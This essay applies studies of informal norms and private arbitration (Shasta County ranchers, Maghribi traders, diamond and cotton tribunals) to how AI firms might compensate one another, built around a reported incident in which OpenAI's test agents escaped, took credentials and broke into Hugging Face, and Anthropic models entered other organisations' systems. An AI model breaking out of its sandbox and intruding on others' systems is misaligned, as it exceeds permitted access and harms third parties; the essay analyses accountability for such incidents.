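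The historian Peter Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, faults both Coase and Ellickson for explaining people's behaviour as rational self-interest, and Yngvesson makes a similar complaint. O'Hara, who insisted on paying because he felt responsible, supports their view. The objection is weaker for companies, which employ people to work out what a dispute will cost. But if ranchers behaved well partly because they would have been ashamed not to, a company with the same incentives and less shame may behave worse.

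The critics weaken the claim that close-knit groups produce the best rules more than the claim that closeness is necessary. Nobody in this debate offers a case in which gossip and unpaid favours restrained someone who did not need his neighbours, and Ellis is a clear case in which they failed. So two firms that fail this test should not rely on norms, but firms that pass may still end up with a norm that gives the victim too little compensation.

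### How far an agent resembles a stray cow

The comparison with cattle works well for responsibility. A rancher does not order his cow into the neighbour's corn, but he profits from the cow and decides how to keep it in. The same is true of a firm and its agents, so the Shasta norm would easily extend to make whoever runs an agent responsible for what it does. An old rule of English law that Ellickson quotes fits too. An owner was not normally liable if his animal injured a person, because cattle do not usually attack people, but he was liable if he knew that this one did. After the earlier escapes, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect what its agents did next.

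When Hugging Face answered OpenAI's message about stolen credentials, it in effect told OpenAI where its agents had been, much as a neighbor might telephone an owner about stray animals.

The most important difference between Shasta County's ranchers and AI firms is distance. Cattle stray onto the land next door, so a rancher and his victim know each other and will nearly always have to deal with each other again. An agent with an internet connection can reach almost any computer in the world, and nothing ensures that the firm behind it knows the victim or will deal with them again.

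Cattle also carry brands, so a rancher who finds a strange animal in his herd can usually see whose it is. If he can't, the county's Brand Inspector will find out. The agents inside Hugging Face carried no mark showing whose they were.

Fences are visible as well. California's definition of a lawful fence requires three tight strands of barbed wire on firm posts no more than sixteen and a half feet apart, with one strand at least four feet off the ground. A neighbour can check this with a tape measure. Other firms cannot see a sandbox inside the company that built it, so they learn that it is faulty when something gets out.

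The norm of putting up with small losses carries over least well. It made sense in Shasta County because the losses were usually a little grass and because almost everyone expected both to cause losses and to suffer them. Even ranchette owners with no cattle had dogs that wandered. Hugging Face's loss was far too big to overlook, and Ellickson found that victims of unusually large losses were more likely to ask for money, even among neighbours. The risk was probably also one-sided, so losses would not even out over time. OpenAI was running hacking tests, and nothing in the record suggests that Hugging Face was exposing OpenAI to anything similar.

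### Applying the conditions to AI firms

No one seems to have done a field study like Ellickson's on AI firms, so what follows relies on the July incident and on some well-known business ties.

OpenAI and Hugging Face do well on repeated dealings. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer and tests its models on tasks whose data Hugging Face hosts, and both firms have reason to expect this to continue. Delangue could also get a meeting. According to 凤凰网科技's *遭失控模型前所未有入侵 这家公司要求OpenAI提供1亿美元算力* (2026), a Chinese report that relays *Business Insider*, he flew to San Francisco to put his requests to OpenAI before he published them. That order seems to fit the norms of the Shasta ranchers, although a victim without Delangue's fame might not have got a meeting.

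Neighbours can offset debts only if they deal with each other over more than one thing, as AI firms often do. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. Engineers move between the leading developers and bring their opinions of former employers with them, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Firms also compare their models on the same standard tests, called benchmarks.

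These ties are weaker than they look. Cloud computing runs on detailed written contracts, so in a dispute a developer and its supplier would probably start from their legal rights, much as Coase's farmer and rancher do. A shared benchmark can be a source of danger, as ExploitGym was. Favours between companies are also easier to forget. Brennan could remember for twenty years that Ellis owed him hay, but the engineer who did another firm a favour may have left, and the lawyer who handles the claim may never have heard of it.

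AI firms do badly on knowledge of each other's conduct. About half of the people who called Shasta County's Animal Control Officer already knew whose animal was in their garden. Hugging Face did not know whose agent was in its systems, and most of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. Firms can learn a lot about a notorious incident once it is public, but they know very little about how carefully a rival runs its tests in an ordinary week, and a norm of taking care would depend on that knowledge.

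*Power to reward and punish.* Hugging Face used the mildest sanction available to it. Delangue's public post worked like gossip, but reached a far bigger audience than any rancher had. Hugging Face could presumably also close OpenAI's accounts, though this would also do Hugging Face some harm. It has no lawful equivalent of the rougher kinds of self-help, because breaking into OpenAI's computers in return would be a crime. Shooting cattle was also a crime, but a company that hacked OpenAI could not count on the tolerance shown to one rancher, who told a law enforcement official that he meant to castrate a troublesome bull and was promised "deaf ears".

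Delangue's later call for mandatory disclosure is closer to what worked on Ellis. It resembles a ranchette owner telephoning the county supervisor, who could change the rule for every rancher at once. Traditional ranchers feared the supervisors more than the police. OpenAI may likewise fear a new law more than it fears Hugging Face, and if so, much of Hugging Face's power comes from the state.

Basic rights are the easiest condition to meet. Nobody disputes that Hugging Face owns its systems or that outsiders have no right to break into them. The law is less settled on who pays when an agent breaks in, but ranchers also managed with only a vague idea of the law on liability.

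### Which pairs of firms pass

A developer and the cloud company that supplies and part-owns it pass this test most clearly. They deal with each other daily, and each could hurt the other badly. But they also need informal norms the least, because they have contracts.

Two leading developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are probably the most like two ranchers, and they narrowly pass this test. Both run dangerous tests, so either could be the next victim, and each has a reason to set a standard it could accept for itself. They also watch each other, which is why Anthropic reviewed its own tests. But they are rivals, and one may gain more from the other's embarrassment than from its gratitude.

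OpenAI and Hugging Face are a borderline case. They deal with each other regularly and in several ways, but information reached Hugging Face late, and OpenAI has much less to lose from a dispute. Hugging Face also belongs to Nvidia's security alliance, which did not include OpenAI at its launch, so the two firms may care most about their reputations with different companies. Firms in this position can expect courtesy and some openness from each other, but they have less reason to expect compensation.

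Most other pairs fail this test. A developer's agent can break into a hospital supplier, a small software company or a university laboratory that has never dealt with the developer and never will. Like Ellis, the developer then doesn't need its victim's good opinion, and the victim has no favours to withhold. Nothing in the Shasta evidence suggests that an informal norm would protect such a victim.

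## Second test: does making good pay the responsible firm?

Fear of losing a partner's goodwill will lead the responsible firm to make good only if the loss would cost it more than making good. Economists compare the two costs using the theory of repeated games, which studies people who face the same choice with each other repeatedly. The comparison requires four quantities and one calculation.

### The cost of refusing

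Suppose a firm's agent has damaged a partner's systems. The firm can make good at a cost of *R*, which covers money, labour, equipment and whatever the firm gives up by disclosing what happened. Or it can refuse, either openly or by keeping quiet about damage that the partner has not noticed or cannot trace.

Refusing costs nothing this year. But the refusal comes to light with probability *q*. If it does, the partner stops dealing with the firm from next year on, and the firm loses *v* a year. The loss *v* covers only dealings the firm could not replace, so it is small if another partner could step in next week.

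A loss next year also matters less than a loss today. The symbol *δ* (delta) stands for what a dollar next year is worth to the firm now. If *δ* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar the year after that is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 cents. A firm short of cash has a lower *δ*.

Seen from today, then, the lost dealings add up to

S = δv + δ²v + δ³v + …

The series never ends, but there is a simple way to add it up. Multiply everything by δ, which gives δS = δ²v + δ³v + …, and subtract this from the first line. Every term cancels except the first, so S − δS = δv, and therefore S = δv/(1 − δ). The firm suffers this loss only if its refusal comes to light, so the expected cost of refusing is q times S. Making good pays when

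**R ≤ qδv/(1 − δ)**

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, the economists Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) put the same condition in words: cheating is unprofitable if the long-term loss from a broken relationship exceeds the short-term gain, provided the parties do not discount the future too heavily.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented except R, the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face requested from OpenAI. Even that figure is approximate, because the computing power could cost OpenAI less than its market price if the machines would otherwise sit idle, or more if OpenAI had to turn customers away.

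If dealings with Hugging Face are worth $20 million a year to OpenAI and δ is 0.9, losing them would cost OpenAI 0.9 × $20 million ÷ 0.1, or $180 million.

| Who would cut ties | Chance that refusal comes to light | Expected cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face alone | Certain | $180 million | Make good |
| Hugging Face alone | One half | $90 million | Refuse |
| Three partners of equal value | One half | $270 million | Make good |

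With one partner, the chance of exposure has to be at least 56% before making good pays. The relationship also has to last. Even if exposure is certain, it takes eight years of lost dealings to outweigh $100 million, and few partnerships in the AI industry can count on lasting that long. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that the two firms would have parted anyway, because one of them closed or changed its business. That lowers δ from 0.9 to 0.81 and the cost of refusing from $180 million to about $85 million, so OpenAI would refuse even if exposure were certain.

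By the time Delangue published his request, everyone knew whose agents had broken in, so q was close to 1. For the two organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models in their systems, q was close to 0 until Anthropic disclosed the access, so fear of losing their business can hardly explain the disclosure.

The same calculation affects how much care a firm takes beforehand. After an accident, the firm will choose the cheaper of making good, which costs R, and refusing. Harm that is easy to hide lowers the expected cost of refusing, so it weakens the firm's incentive to prevent accidents as well as its incentive to compensate for them. If a monitoring system cuts the chance of a $100 million accident by 20 percentage points, a firm that expects to make good should be willing to spend up to $20 million on it. But if the chance of exposure is only one in ten, refusing costs an expected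 $18 million, and the same system is worth only $3.6 million to the firm.

### When other partners join in

The three-partner case depends on two firms punishing a wrong done to someone else. The best-known study of why anyone might do this concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century.

A merchant in Cairo who wanted to sell goods in Palermo could avoid a long voyage by having another trader sell them for him. (Economists call such a trader an agent, but "representative" avoids confusion with software agents.) The representative could report a lower price than he received and pocket the difference, and the merchant had no easy way to check.

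Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that a "coalition" of traders kept representatives honest. Under his definition, as quoted by Edwards and Ogilvie, members hired only other members, and none would hire a representative who had cheated any of them. If someone later cheated that representative, the other members did not count it as cheating. A dishonest representative therefore risked losing his income from the whole group, which makes v much larger in the inequality.

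*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) gives a purely selfish reason for a merchant in Sicily to turn away a capable representative over a quarrel in Egypt. A man whom everyone else already shuns has little future income to protect, so he has less to lose by cheating again, and the merchant does better to hire someone with a clean record. This arrangement doesn't require outrage or punishment for merchants who break ranks, but it does require traders to expect that others will shun a cheater too. If they believe that only the victim and the victim's close associates will respond, the merchant in Sicily has no reason to join in.

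This reasoning applies only partly to AI firms. A company about to rely on a developer that had refused Hugging Face might well wonder whether it would be treated the same way, and it would worry more if other partners had already left. But the shared expectation seems to be missing. None of OpenAI's other partners appears to have threatened to leave over Hugging Face's request, and OpenAI probably did not expect them to.

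Using game theory, Kandori (1992) found in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only what has happened to them personally. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) describe how this works when members keep changing partners and never learn their partners' identities. Anyone who is cheated then cheats every later partner, and those partners do the same. The cheating eventually spreads back to the person who started it, so people stay honest to avoid ruining the market they depend on.

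The industry would be unwise to rely on this kind of punishment. Hugging Face, after being harmed by an unknown firm's agents, would refuse to make good any harm its own agents caused, whoever the victim was. Most of the punishment would fall on innocent firms, and a single accident could trigger it.

Kandori's other, more useful result is that a group can achieve any outcome that benefits everyone if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the group updates the labels systematically. Members then don't need to know each other personally. A public register of harms caused by agents, recording whether the responsible firm had made good, would provide such labels for AI firms. At present they rely on the news, which covers OpenAI closely but hardly mentions most firms that run agents.

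### The dispute over the Maghribi letters

Most of what historians know about the Maghribi traders comes from letters left in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. Edwards and Ogilvie re-examined the published letters and concluded that they contain no evidence of a coalition. The traders registered their partnerships in court, sued one another there, and sometimes had the Muslim authorities send soldiers to collect a debt. They also formed partnerships with Muslims. News travelled so slowly that two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Such delays would have weakened the threat of a boycott.

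The two sides disagree most sharply about Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem who complained in a 1055 letter that people were accusing him of taking a Maghribi man's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with Abun and resumed them only after he had compensated the victim. Edwards and Ogilvie found that the letter names one man, in Cairo, who had stopped answering Abun, and that the two were doing business again within four years. They found no mention of compensation in any of Abun's surviving letters.

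Greif replied that his critics had relied on a translation that placed Abun's accusers in a court of law, when the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather. He also cited another letter, in which Abun complained that nobody in those lands would go into business with him. Both are good answers. On Sicily, Greif only infers that Abun's correspondent had family there and must have told them. His five-point reply on the case does not address compensation, which matters most to a harmed firm because shunning a cheat does not repay the person he cheated.

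Greif's broader evidence is stronger. Of the at least 550 Maghribi partners and representatives in the letters his critics drew on, he counts no more than ten Muslims, or under 2%. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, outsiders sent or carried at least 18.3% of what merchants traded abroad through representatives. About 15% of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns how other traders had behaved, as one would expect if reputations mattered across the group. Greif contrasts this with a Genoese archive of thousands of letters, in which merchants never broadcast the details of a deal to outsiders. But that archive dates from the sixteenth century, so the contrast may reflect five hundred years of change in trade as much as a difference between the two groups.

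The two sides have also moved closer than their tone suggests. In the journal version of their article, *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements, though they say it had no clear membership and worked alongside the courts. Greif says he always recognised that the traders used courts, and that courts helped by defining misconduct and making it public.

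A sparse network of partners would be enough in the hypothetical example. If there is an even chance of exposure, the risk of losing two partners worth $20 million a year each brings the expected cost of refusing to $180 million. That is well above R, so the rest of the industry would not need to change how it deals with the firm. The Maghribi evidence gives much less support to the idea that reputation alone is enough, because both sides of the debate describe traders who could also go to court.

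### Why large groups punish less well

In 2004 Avinash Dixit, an economist who studies trade without effective law, set out what group punishment requires. As Edwards and Ogilvie summarise him, news of misconduct has to reach every member quickly, so that punishment comes soon enough to matter, and accurately, so that no offender escapes.

These conditions explain why such systems weaken as a group grows. News takes longer to spread, and each year of delay multiplies the cost of refusing by δ. In the three-partner example, a two-year delay cuts that cost from $270 million to about $219 million. Members of a large group are also less likely to know the accused or the accuser, so they find it harder to judge whether an accusation is true. An offender can also find new partners who haven't heard about the offence, which lowers v. The extra people who could punish an offender help only if they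 hear about the offence and believe it. The economic historian Douglass North, whom Edwards and Ogilvie also quote, thought that the Maghribi system suited small, homogeneous groups and not the impersonal trade of a growing market.

News of a notorious incident involving an AI firm now spreads widely within hours. Accurate information about how firms behave is still hard to get, because any company can now run an agent and nobody keeps track of how thousands of small firms treat the people their agents harm.

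### Weak points in the sum

The inequality is based on the assumption that a partner who learns of a refusal will act on it. But cutting ties costs the partner money too. Suppose Hugging Face earns $5 million a year from its dealings with OpenAI (another invented figure). With δ at 0.9, cutting ties would cost Hugging Face $45 million and come too late to prevent the refusal. If OpenAI expects Hugging Face to cut ties only half the time, the expected cost of refusing halves, just as it does when the chance of exposure halves.

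Delangue said nothing in July that sounded like such a threat. *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) reports that he told CNN on 31 July that the two companies were having "good conversations" and that OpenAI had been a good partner even before the intrusion. This was polite and may have been wise, but he also let OpenAI know that the dealings would probably continue whatever it decided.

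Some punishments burden the punisher less than others. Posner and Rasmusen, in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, distinguish sanctions that are burdensome to impose from others, such as guilt, shame and the information a violation reveals. A firm that refuses to make good shows how it treats people it has harmed, and others may avoid it to protect themselves. Punishers can even profit. When a Cairo merchant accused a Tunisian trader called Yahya of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people who owed Yahya money withheld it.

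Yahya's case also shows how group punishment can go wrong. His debtors punished him without waiting to find out whether the accusation was true. Yahya protested his innocence, and the leader of the Jewish community in North Africa told him that his accuser had done this sort of thing before.

For AI firms the likelier mistake is to confuse an accident with carelessness, because outsiders cannot see how well a firm had sealed its tests. The Shasta County norm of answering for damage regardless of fault gets round some of this difficulty, because other firms then only have to know whether the responsible firm made good, which is much easier to observe than whether it took care. Trouble starts if they punish the accident itself. A firm that will lose its partners whether it pays or not has no reason to pay. (How many accidents partners should overlook before they stop trusting a firm belongs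 with the question of novelty.)

The sum so far also counts only business partners, although a firm that refuses may lose the respect of its staff, customers and officials. Those losses could easily change the result. In the example where refusing costs $90 million, OpenAI would make good if refusing also put a little over $2 million a year of other goodwill at risk, and losing a few senior researchers might cost that much.

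But v should include only what the firm would lose by refusing and keep by making good. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for answers about the breach. They wanted to know how OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, which a grant of computing power would not have explained. Much of the damage to OpenAI's reputation probably could not be repaired by compensation either. That damage gave the company a strong reason to fix its tests and a weaker one to compensate Hugging Face.

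For these reasons, we cannot tell from OpenAI's silence on the $100 million whether it calculated that refusing would be cheaper. It may instead have thought the figure unreasonable or still have been negotiating. A harmed firm can still use the inequality to find the weak point in its own position before it asks for a remedy. It can reduce R by requesting something that costs the other firm little, raise q by publishing what it knows, or raise v by finding other firms that will support it.

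### Where the remaining tests enter the sum

Each of the remaining tests concerns a quantity that this section has taken as given.

| Test still to come | Quantity affected | How the sum goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a judge whom both sides accept, and a penalty that hurts? | q and v | Other firms hear about the quarrel but cannot tell who is right, so they do nothing. Expulsion from a trade would put dealings with every member at stake. |
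| Do the parties agree on what the responsible firm owes? | R | The firm pays what it thinks is fair, and the victim regards this as a refusal. |
| Does the harm reach anyone outside the group? | v | An outsider has no dealings to withdraw. If nobody else acts for the outsider, refusing costs nothing. |
| Can the weaker side insist on its due? | v, for each side | The victim would lose more from a break than the responsible firm would, so its threat to leave is hard to believe. |
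| Is this the first harm of its kind? | R, q and v | Nobody knows what a normal settlement costs, or whether other firms would punish a refusal. |

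## Third test: is there a judge, and a penalty that hurts?

Other firms will punish a refusal to make amends only if they hear about it and can tell who is right. After the July intrusion, nobody outside OpenAI could check why its staff had let the tests continue, and nobody had the authority to decide what OpenAI owed. Some trades solve this problem by choosing judges from their own members and threatening to punish anyone who defies them. The best-studied example is the New York diamond trade.

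### Why diamond dealers stayed out of court

A New York diamond dealer often sold stones on a promise to pay in thirty or sixty days, sealed with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche* ("luck and blessing"). If the buyer didn't pay, the seller could in theory sue. Bernstein found in her 1992 study of the trade that a New York court could take up to three years to reach a judgment. The court would then add interest to the debt, but would usually refuse to compensate the seller for lost profits, because judges thought these too speculative. By then a seller with little spare cash might have defaulted on his own debts and damaged his reputation, and the court wouldn't compensate him for that either.

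Dealers also valued secrecy, partly because their profits depended on contacts they wanted to hide from rivals. A dealer who aired the trade's business in court lost standing, even if he was only defending himself against a baseless claim. Bernstein rejected the simpler explanation that dealers wanted to save the cost of drafting contracts. They already used weight slips and bills of sale, so a standard legal form would have cost little more.

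Richman (2009), in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, puts more weight on how easily a cheat could escape. Diamonds are small, hard to trace and valuable everywhere, so a buyer who doesn't want to pay can take them abroad, where a New York judgment may be worthless.

Bernstein's reasons apply fairly well to AI firms. A court might struggle to put a dollar value on the disruption at Hugging Face, and a lawsuit could outlast several generations of AI models. Richman's reason applies much less, since OpenAI has offices, customers and bank accounts within reach of American courts. AI firms might therefore prefer a private judge, but they have less need of one than diamond dealers did.

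### A court inside a trading club

The dealers' judges belonged to the Diamond Dealers Club, which had about 2,000 members when Bernstein studied it and usually had a waiting list. Roughly 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a member's hands, so a dealer outside the club was at a serious disadvantage.

To join, a dealer needed two years in the industry and had to answer whatever the board asked. The club posted his photograph for ten days so that members could object. A new member paid $5,000 plus $1,000 a year, and for the first two years the board could remove him for any reason. He also agreed in writing to bring every diamond dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators. If he sued instead, the club could fine or expel him, and the court would decline to hear the case.

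Members brought about 150 disputes a year. They first had to attempt conciliation, which settled most disputes, and thirty to forty went to judgment. The arbitrators were fellow dealers whom the members had elected for two years. They had to decide within ten days of the hearing, and their decision was binding even on a party who didn't attend. They could award any sum they thought right, including a punitive one. In one case a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

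The club kept both the dispute and the result secret if the loser paid promptly. If he had not paid within ten working days, it posted his picture and the unpaid judgment in the clubroom and notified the other diamond exchanges in a world federation, which then had twenty members.

This rule dealt with a problem from the second test, that a firm has no reason to pay if it will lose its partners either way. A dealer who had done wrong could pay and carry on trading with his reputation nearly intact, despite some gossip, but if he refused, everyone he might trade with was almost certain to find out. In the inequality, the club pushed *q* close to 1 only for refusals, and raised *v* from the value of one relationship to the value of a career.

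But secrecy also kept useful information from other dealers. Bernstein describes a dispute over a new treatment that hid flaws in a diamond from the naked eye. A dealer had sold a treated stone without disclosing the treatment, and claimed he hadn't known about it. The arbitrators cancelled the sale but fined him very little, because few dealers had heard of the treatment. They intended to fine the next offender heavily, and one of them wanted to write an opinion explaining this. But under the club's rules they gave no reasons, so dealers who heard about the small fine could easily have concluded that the offence was minor.

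Such a rule would hurt AI firms more. When an agent escapes through a flaw in widely used software, other firms using that software need to know quickly, whether or not the responsible firm has paid. AI firms could copy the diamond dealers' threat to expose a firm that refuses to pay, but they would have to disclose the technical facts separately, in every case.

### When expulsion failed

The club also had milder penalties. A committee on the trading floor could fine a member up to $1,000 or keep him out for up to twenty days. When a member did not pay a judgment, the arbitrators suspended him more often than they expelled him, because an expelled dealer has little left to lose and may sue.

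Martin Rapaport did sue after the club expelled him in the early 1980s. He published a weekly list of diamond prices, which many dealers hated because it helped retailers work out what wholesalers had paid. The club's official reason for expelling him was that he had insulted the trade in the press. Rapaport settled and got his membership back. The publicity led the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, to investigate the club, though it later dropped the matter. By the time Bernstein wrote, Rapaport was one of the club's arbitrators and dealers around the world used his list.

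Bernstein's explanation is that Rapaport had not cheated anyone. Dealers shun people who break promises because trading with them is dangerous, and trading with Rapaport was not. The club could take away his seat in the trading hall but could not make its members treat him as untrustworthy. After his case, it became more reluctant to expel anyone, and before doing so it obtained a court order confirming the arbitrators' decision.

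An AI industry body would face the same limit. If it expels a firm because its agent escaped, the firm's partners may ignore the expulsion if they see the escape as bad luck that could have happened to them. They are more likely to respect an expulsion for refusing to pay an award, because that is much closer to breaking a promise.

### Cotton merchants wrote their reasons down

The American cotton trade shows that a private court can circulate its opinions. Bernstein's *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* describes two main tribunals. One, the Board of Appeals, handles disputes between merchants, who sell cotton, and mills, which buy it. The merchants' and mills' associations each appoint one arbitrator. The two can call in a third if they disagree, but in 28 cases between 1975 and 1996 they never needed to. They decide from documents alone, with the parties' names blacked out.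 Their written opinions, which also omit the names, go to all members of both associations.

The second tribunal, at the Memphis Cotton Exchange, has seven arbitrators who hear witnesses. Its opinions name the parties but are private. The exchange can expel a member who refuses to arbitrate or to obey an award. Expulsion is a serious threat because the exchange's ninety or so member firms typically handle about three-quarters of the American cotton trade.

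Members could therefore learn from the Board's decisions without learning who had lost. But in 1967 the chairman of a very large cotton company wrote to the merchants' association for the name of a seller who had refused to be bound by arbitration after a crop failure. Like the diamond dealers, he mainly wanted to know who had defied the judges.

AI firms could use the cotton model for small incidents, but not for notorious ones. An arbitrator would recognise a case in which 700 agents attacked a site that hosts AI models, however much of it was blacked out. The Board's way of appointing arbitrators would be more useful, because it gives each side of the trade an arbitrator it trusts. Hugging Face would have little reason to accept a judge chosen only by the large developers.

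The Memphis exchange ran into this difficulty with nonmembers. In 1995 it set up a separate tribunal for their disputes, with arbitrators chosen by agreement between the parties and stronger powers to obtain evidence. The board disliked the evidence rule but adopted it on a lawyer's advice, because it wanted outsiders to see the tribunal as fair.

### Family, religion and the fear of exclusion

For a dealer holding a fortune in other people's diamonds, a single theft could be worth more than years of honest profit, so the inequality would often favour stealing if a posted photograph were the only deterrent. Richman explains why dealers seldom stole by looking at their lives outside the clubroom.

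Most dealers came from family businesses. A newcomer usually needed a relative or friend in the trade to vouch for him, and a dealer could pass his good name on to his children. This solved the end-game problem from game theory, which is that someone about to retire has no future trade to lose. A retiring dealer who cheated would still have ruined his children's prospects.

Most members of the club also belonged to observant Jewish communities. Synagogues and other institutions in these communities gave honours and scarce services to respected members and withheld them from those with bad reputations. A dealer who defaulted could therefore lose both his business and his place in his community. Bernstein adds that the arbitrators sometimes turned to rabbinical courts, which could ban a person from community life altogether.

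Religion also helped keep the information accurate. Jewish law, as Richman describes it, forbids people to spread damaging falsehoods, or even damaging truths without good reason, but requires them to pass on a damaging truth that the listener needs. A merchant deciding whether to extend credit, for example, needs to know about a default.

These ties raised both *v* and *δ*, since a dealer who cared about his grandchildren's standing gave great weight to the distant future. AI companies have no close equivalent, and their jobs do not pass from parent to child. Their researchers may care about their standing with friends at other laboratories, which could push a firm to behave well. But an executive who refuses a claim may leave before the consequences arrive.

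### What weakened as the trade spread

Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation* (2008) describes how the diamond trade outgrew the community that had dominated it for centuries. From the 1980s, families of Palanpuri Jains, a religious minority from the Indian state of Gujarat, built a cutting industry on low wages and inherited skill. By 2008 Indian shops polished nine out of ten diamonds and employed more than 700,000 people. Israel's cutting industry shrank, Antwerp gained a large Indian community, and New York's dealers elected an Indian merchant to the board of their exchange.

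The Palanpuris had their own family network and long experience of trading without help from courts, so this was not simply modern business replacing old family ties. Richman thought this background had prepared them well for international trade. However, there were now several communities where there had been one, and a synagogue could not discipline a Jain merchant. Richman expected further globalisation to test these networks severely. *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (Richman 2017) reports that trust among merchants had eroded and that they had also lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

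Bernstein had seen signs of strain much earlier. She reported that even within one exchange, a sixty-year-old might abhor a practice that a thirty-year-old considered ethical. Officials of the world federation hoped that technology could partly replace personal acquaintance, and were considering a fax machine for every exchange and a computer database of judgments. Faster news would have helped dealers find out who had defaulted, but it would not have given a defaulter a community to lose or made him think the arbitrators fair.

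The cotton trade had similar trouble. Cotton Grower's *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade* said that textile production in developing countries had grown faster than respect for contracts and arbitration awards. The article also mentioned a severe economic slump, which makes breaking contracts more tempting anywhere, so globalisation may not be the only cause.

The diamond trade lost its single community, its shared idea of fair dealing and its trust in the judges within a few decades, so nobody can say with confidence which loss did the most damage. AI firms have never been a single community. They compete across national and political divides, new ones appear constantly, and anyone can run an agent without a sponsor. A private court for AI firms can work only if its penalties hurt companies whose owners and staff have little in common.

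### What AI firms have instead of a club

No AI industry body works nearly as well as a court as the Diamond Dealers Club does. The most exclusive is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit group of leading developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members in the Forum's information-sharing scheme: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hugging Face is not one of them.

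The Forum does have entry conditions. According to a copy of its membership page on Longterm Wiki, firms must publicly acknowledge AI safety risks, be able to delay or suspend a release on safety grounds, and commit money and time for at least three years. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Even this took a year of preparation, in which the Forum defined the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

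According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. But a member that receives information may use it only for listed safety purposes, such as improving its monitoring or testing its models. The list does not include pressing a claim against another member, and the Forum's brief describes no tribunal, fine or expulsion.

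There is a sensible reason for this. The Frontier Model Forum argues that firms will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. Diamond arbitrators did not have to rely on offenders' admissions, because they needed to know only who had failed to pay whom, and the victim could tell them.

The members cooperate more readily against outsiders. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the Forum to share information about rivals who copy their models by training on the outputs. All three firms want to stop that copying, but members' interests differ when one member's agent has damaged another's systems.

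Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance is much broader, with over 120 organisations. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the alliance's plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, announced on 4 August 2026. Under the draft, firms would report incidents and near misses confidentially and promptly notify any organisation affected. Experts would review everything from the model to the people supervising it, and no single vendor would control the findings.

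Prompt notification would fill one of the worst gaps in the present arrangements, because victims may not notice an intrusion on their own. SAFE could also collect near misses that never make the news. But it was still a proposal, open to comment, and its backers wanted it to focus on shared learning rather than blame or enforcement. Victims might learn from the exchange what had happened but still have to argue about compensation without its help.

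OpenAI and Anthropic put forward their own plan around the start of October. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that outside experts could help investigate dangerous behaviour by AI, but that the companies would still control access. Establishing the facts is a large part of judging, so in that respect the plan is closer to a court than the other two. But company control over access also limited METR and Redwood's study of the July intrusion. A company with that control can keep investigators away from the most awkward questions, whereas a diamond dealer who stayed away from his hearing lost control of the outcome.

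| Body | Who belongs | What members undertake | Power to judge or expel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond Dealers Club, as of 1992 | About 2,000 dealers | To arbitrate disputes and pay awards | Both |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers in the sharing scheme | To share some safety information voluntarily | Neither described |
| SAFE (proposed) | Open to comment; its sponsor has over 120 members | To report in confidence and notify those affected | Reviews incidents, but not to enforce |
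| OpenAI and Anthropic's plan | The two companies | To let outside experts help investigate | Investigation, with access the companies control |

More than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter in August calling for a "collective response" to AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026). It is much easier for companies to sign such a letter than to agree to obey a judge.

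### Mediation without a judge

Two firms that cannot agree on a judge can still hire a mediator, who helps them reach a settlement but cannot impose one. JAMS proposes mediation for incidents like the July intrusion. It argues that the industry now either stays silent until an incident gets too big to hide or goes to full litigation.

Under the proposal, engineers from both firms would work with neutral experts to agree on an account of what happened, without publishing trade secrets. The firms would then negotiate enforceable commitments about how they test agents and how quickly they notify each other. They could also agree on how legitimate defenders get access to powerful AI tools during an attack, when the usual safety filters might hinder them. JAMS expects the process to be faster than a lawsuit and less damaging to the firms' relationship.

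This would have suited OpenAI and Hugging Face in late July. They were on good terms but disagreed widely about what OpenAI should hand over. A mediator might have found a compromise between a place in an existing access programme and $100 million of computing power, and neutral experts might have seen more of the execution traces than OpenAI was willing to publish.

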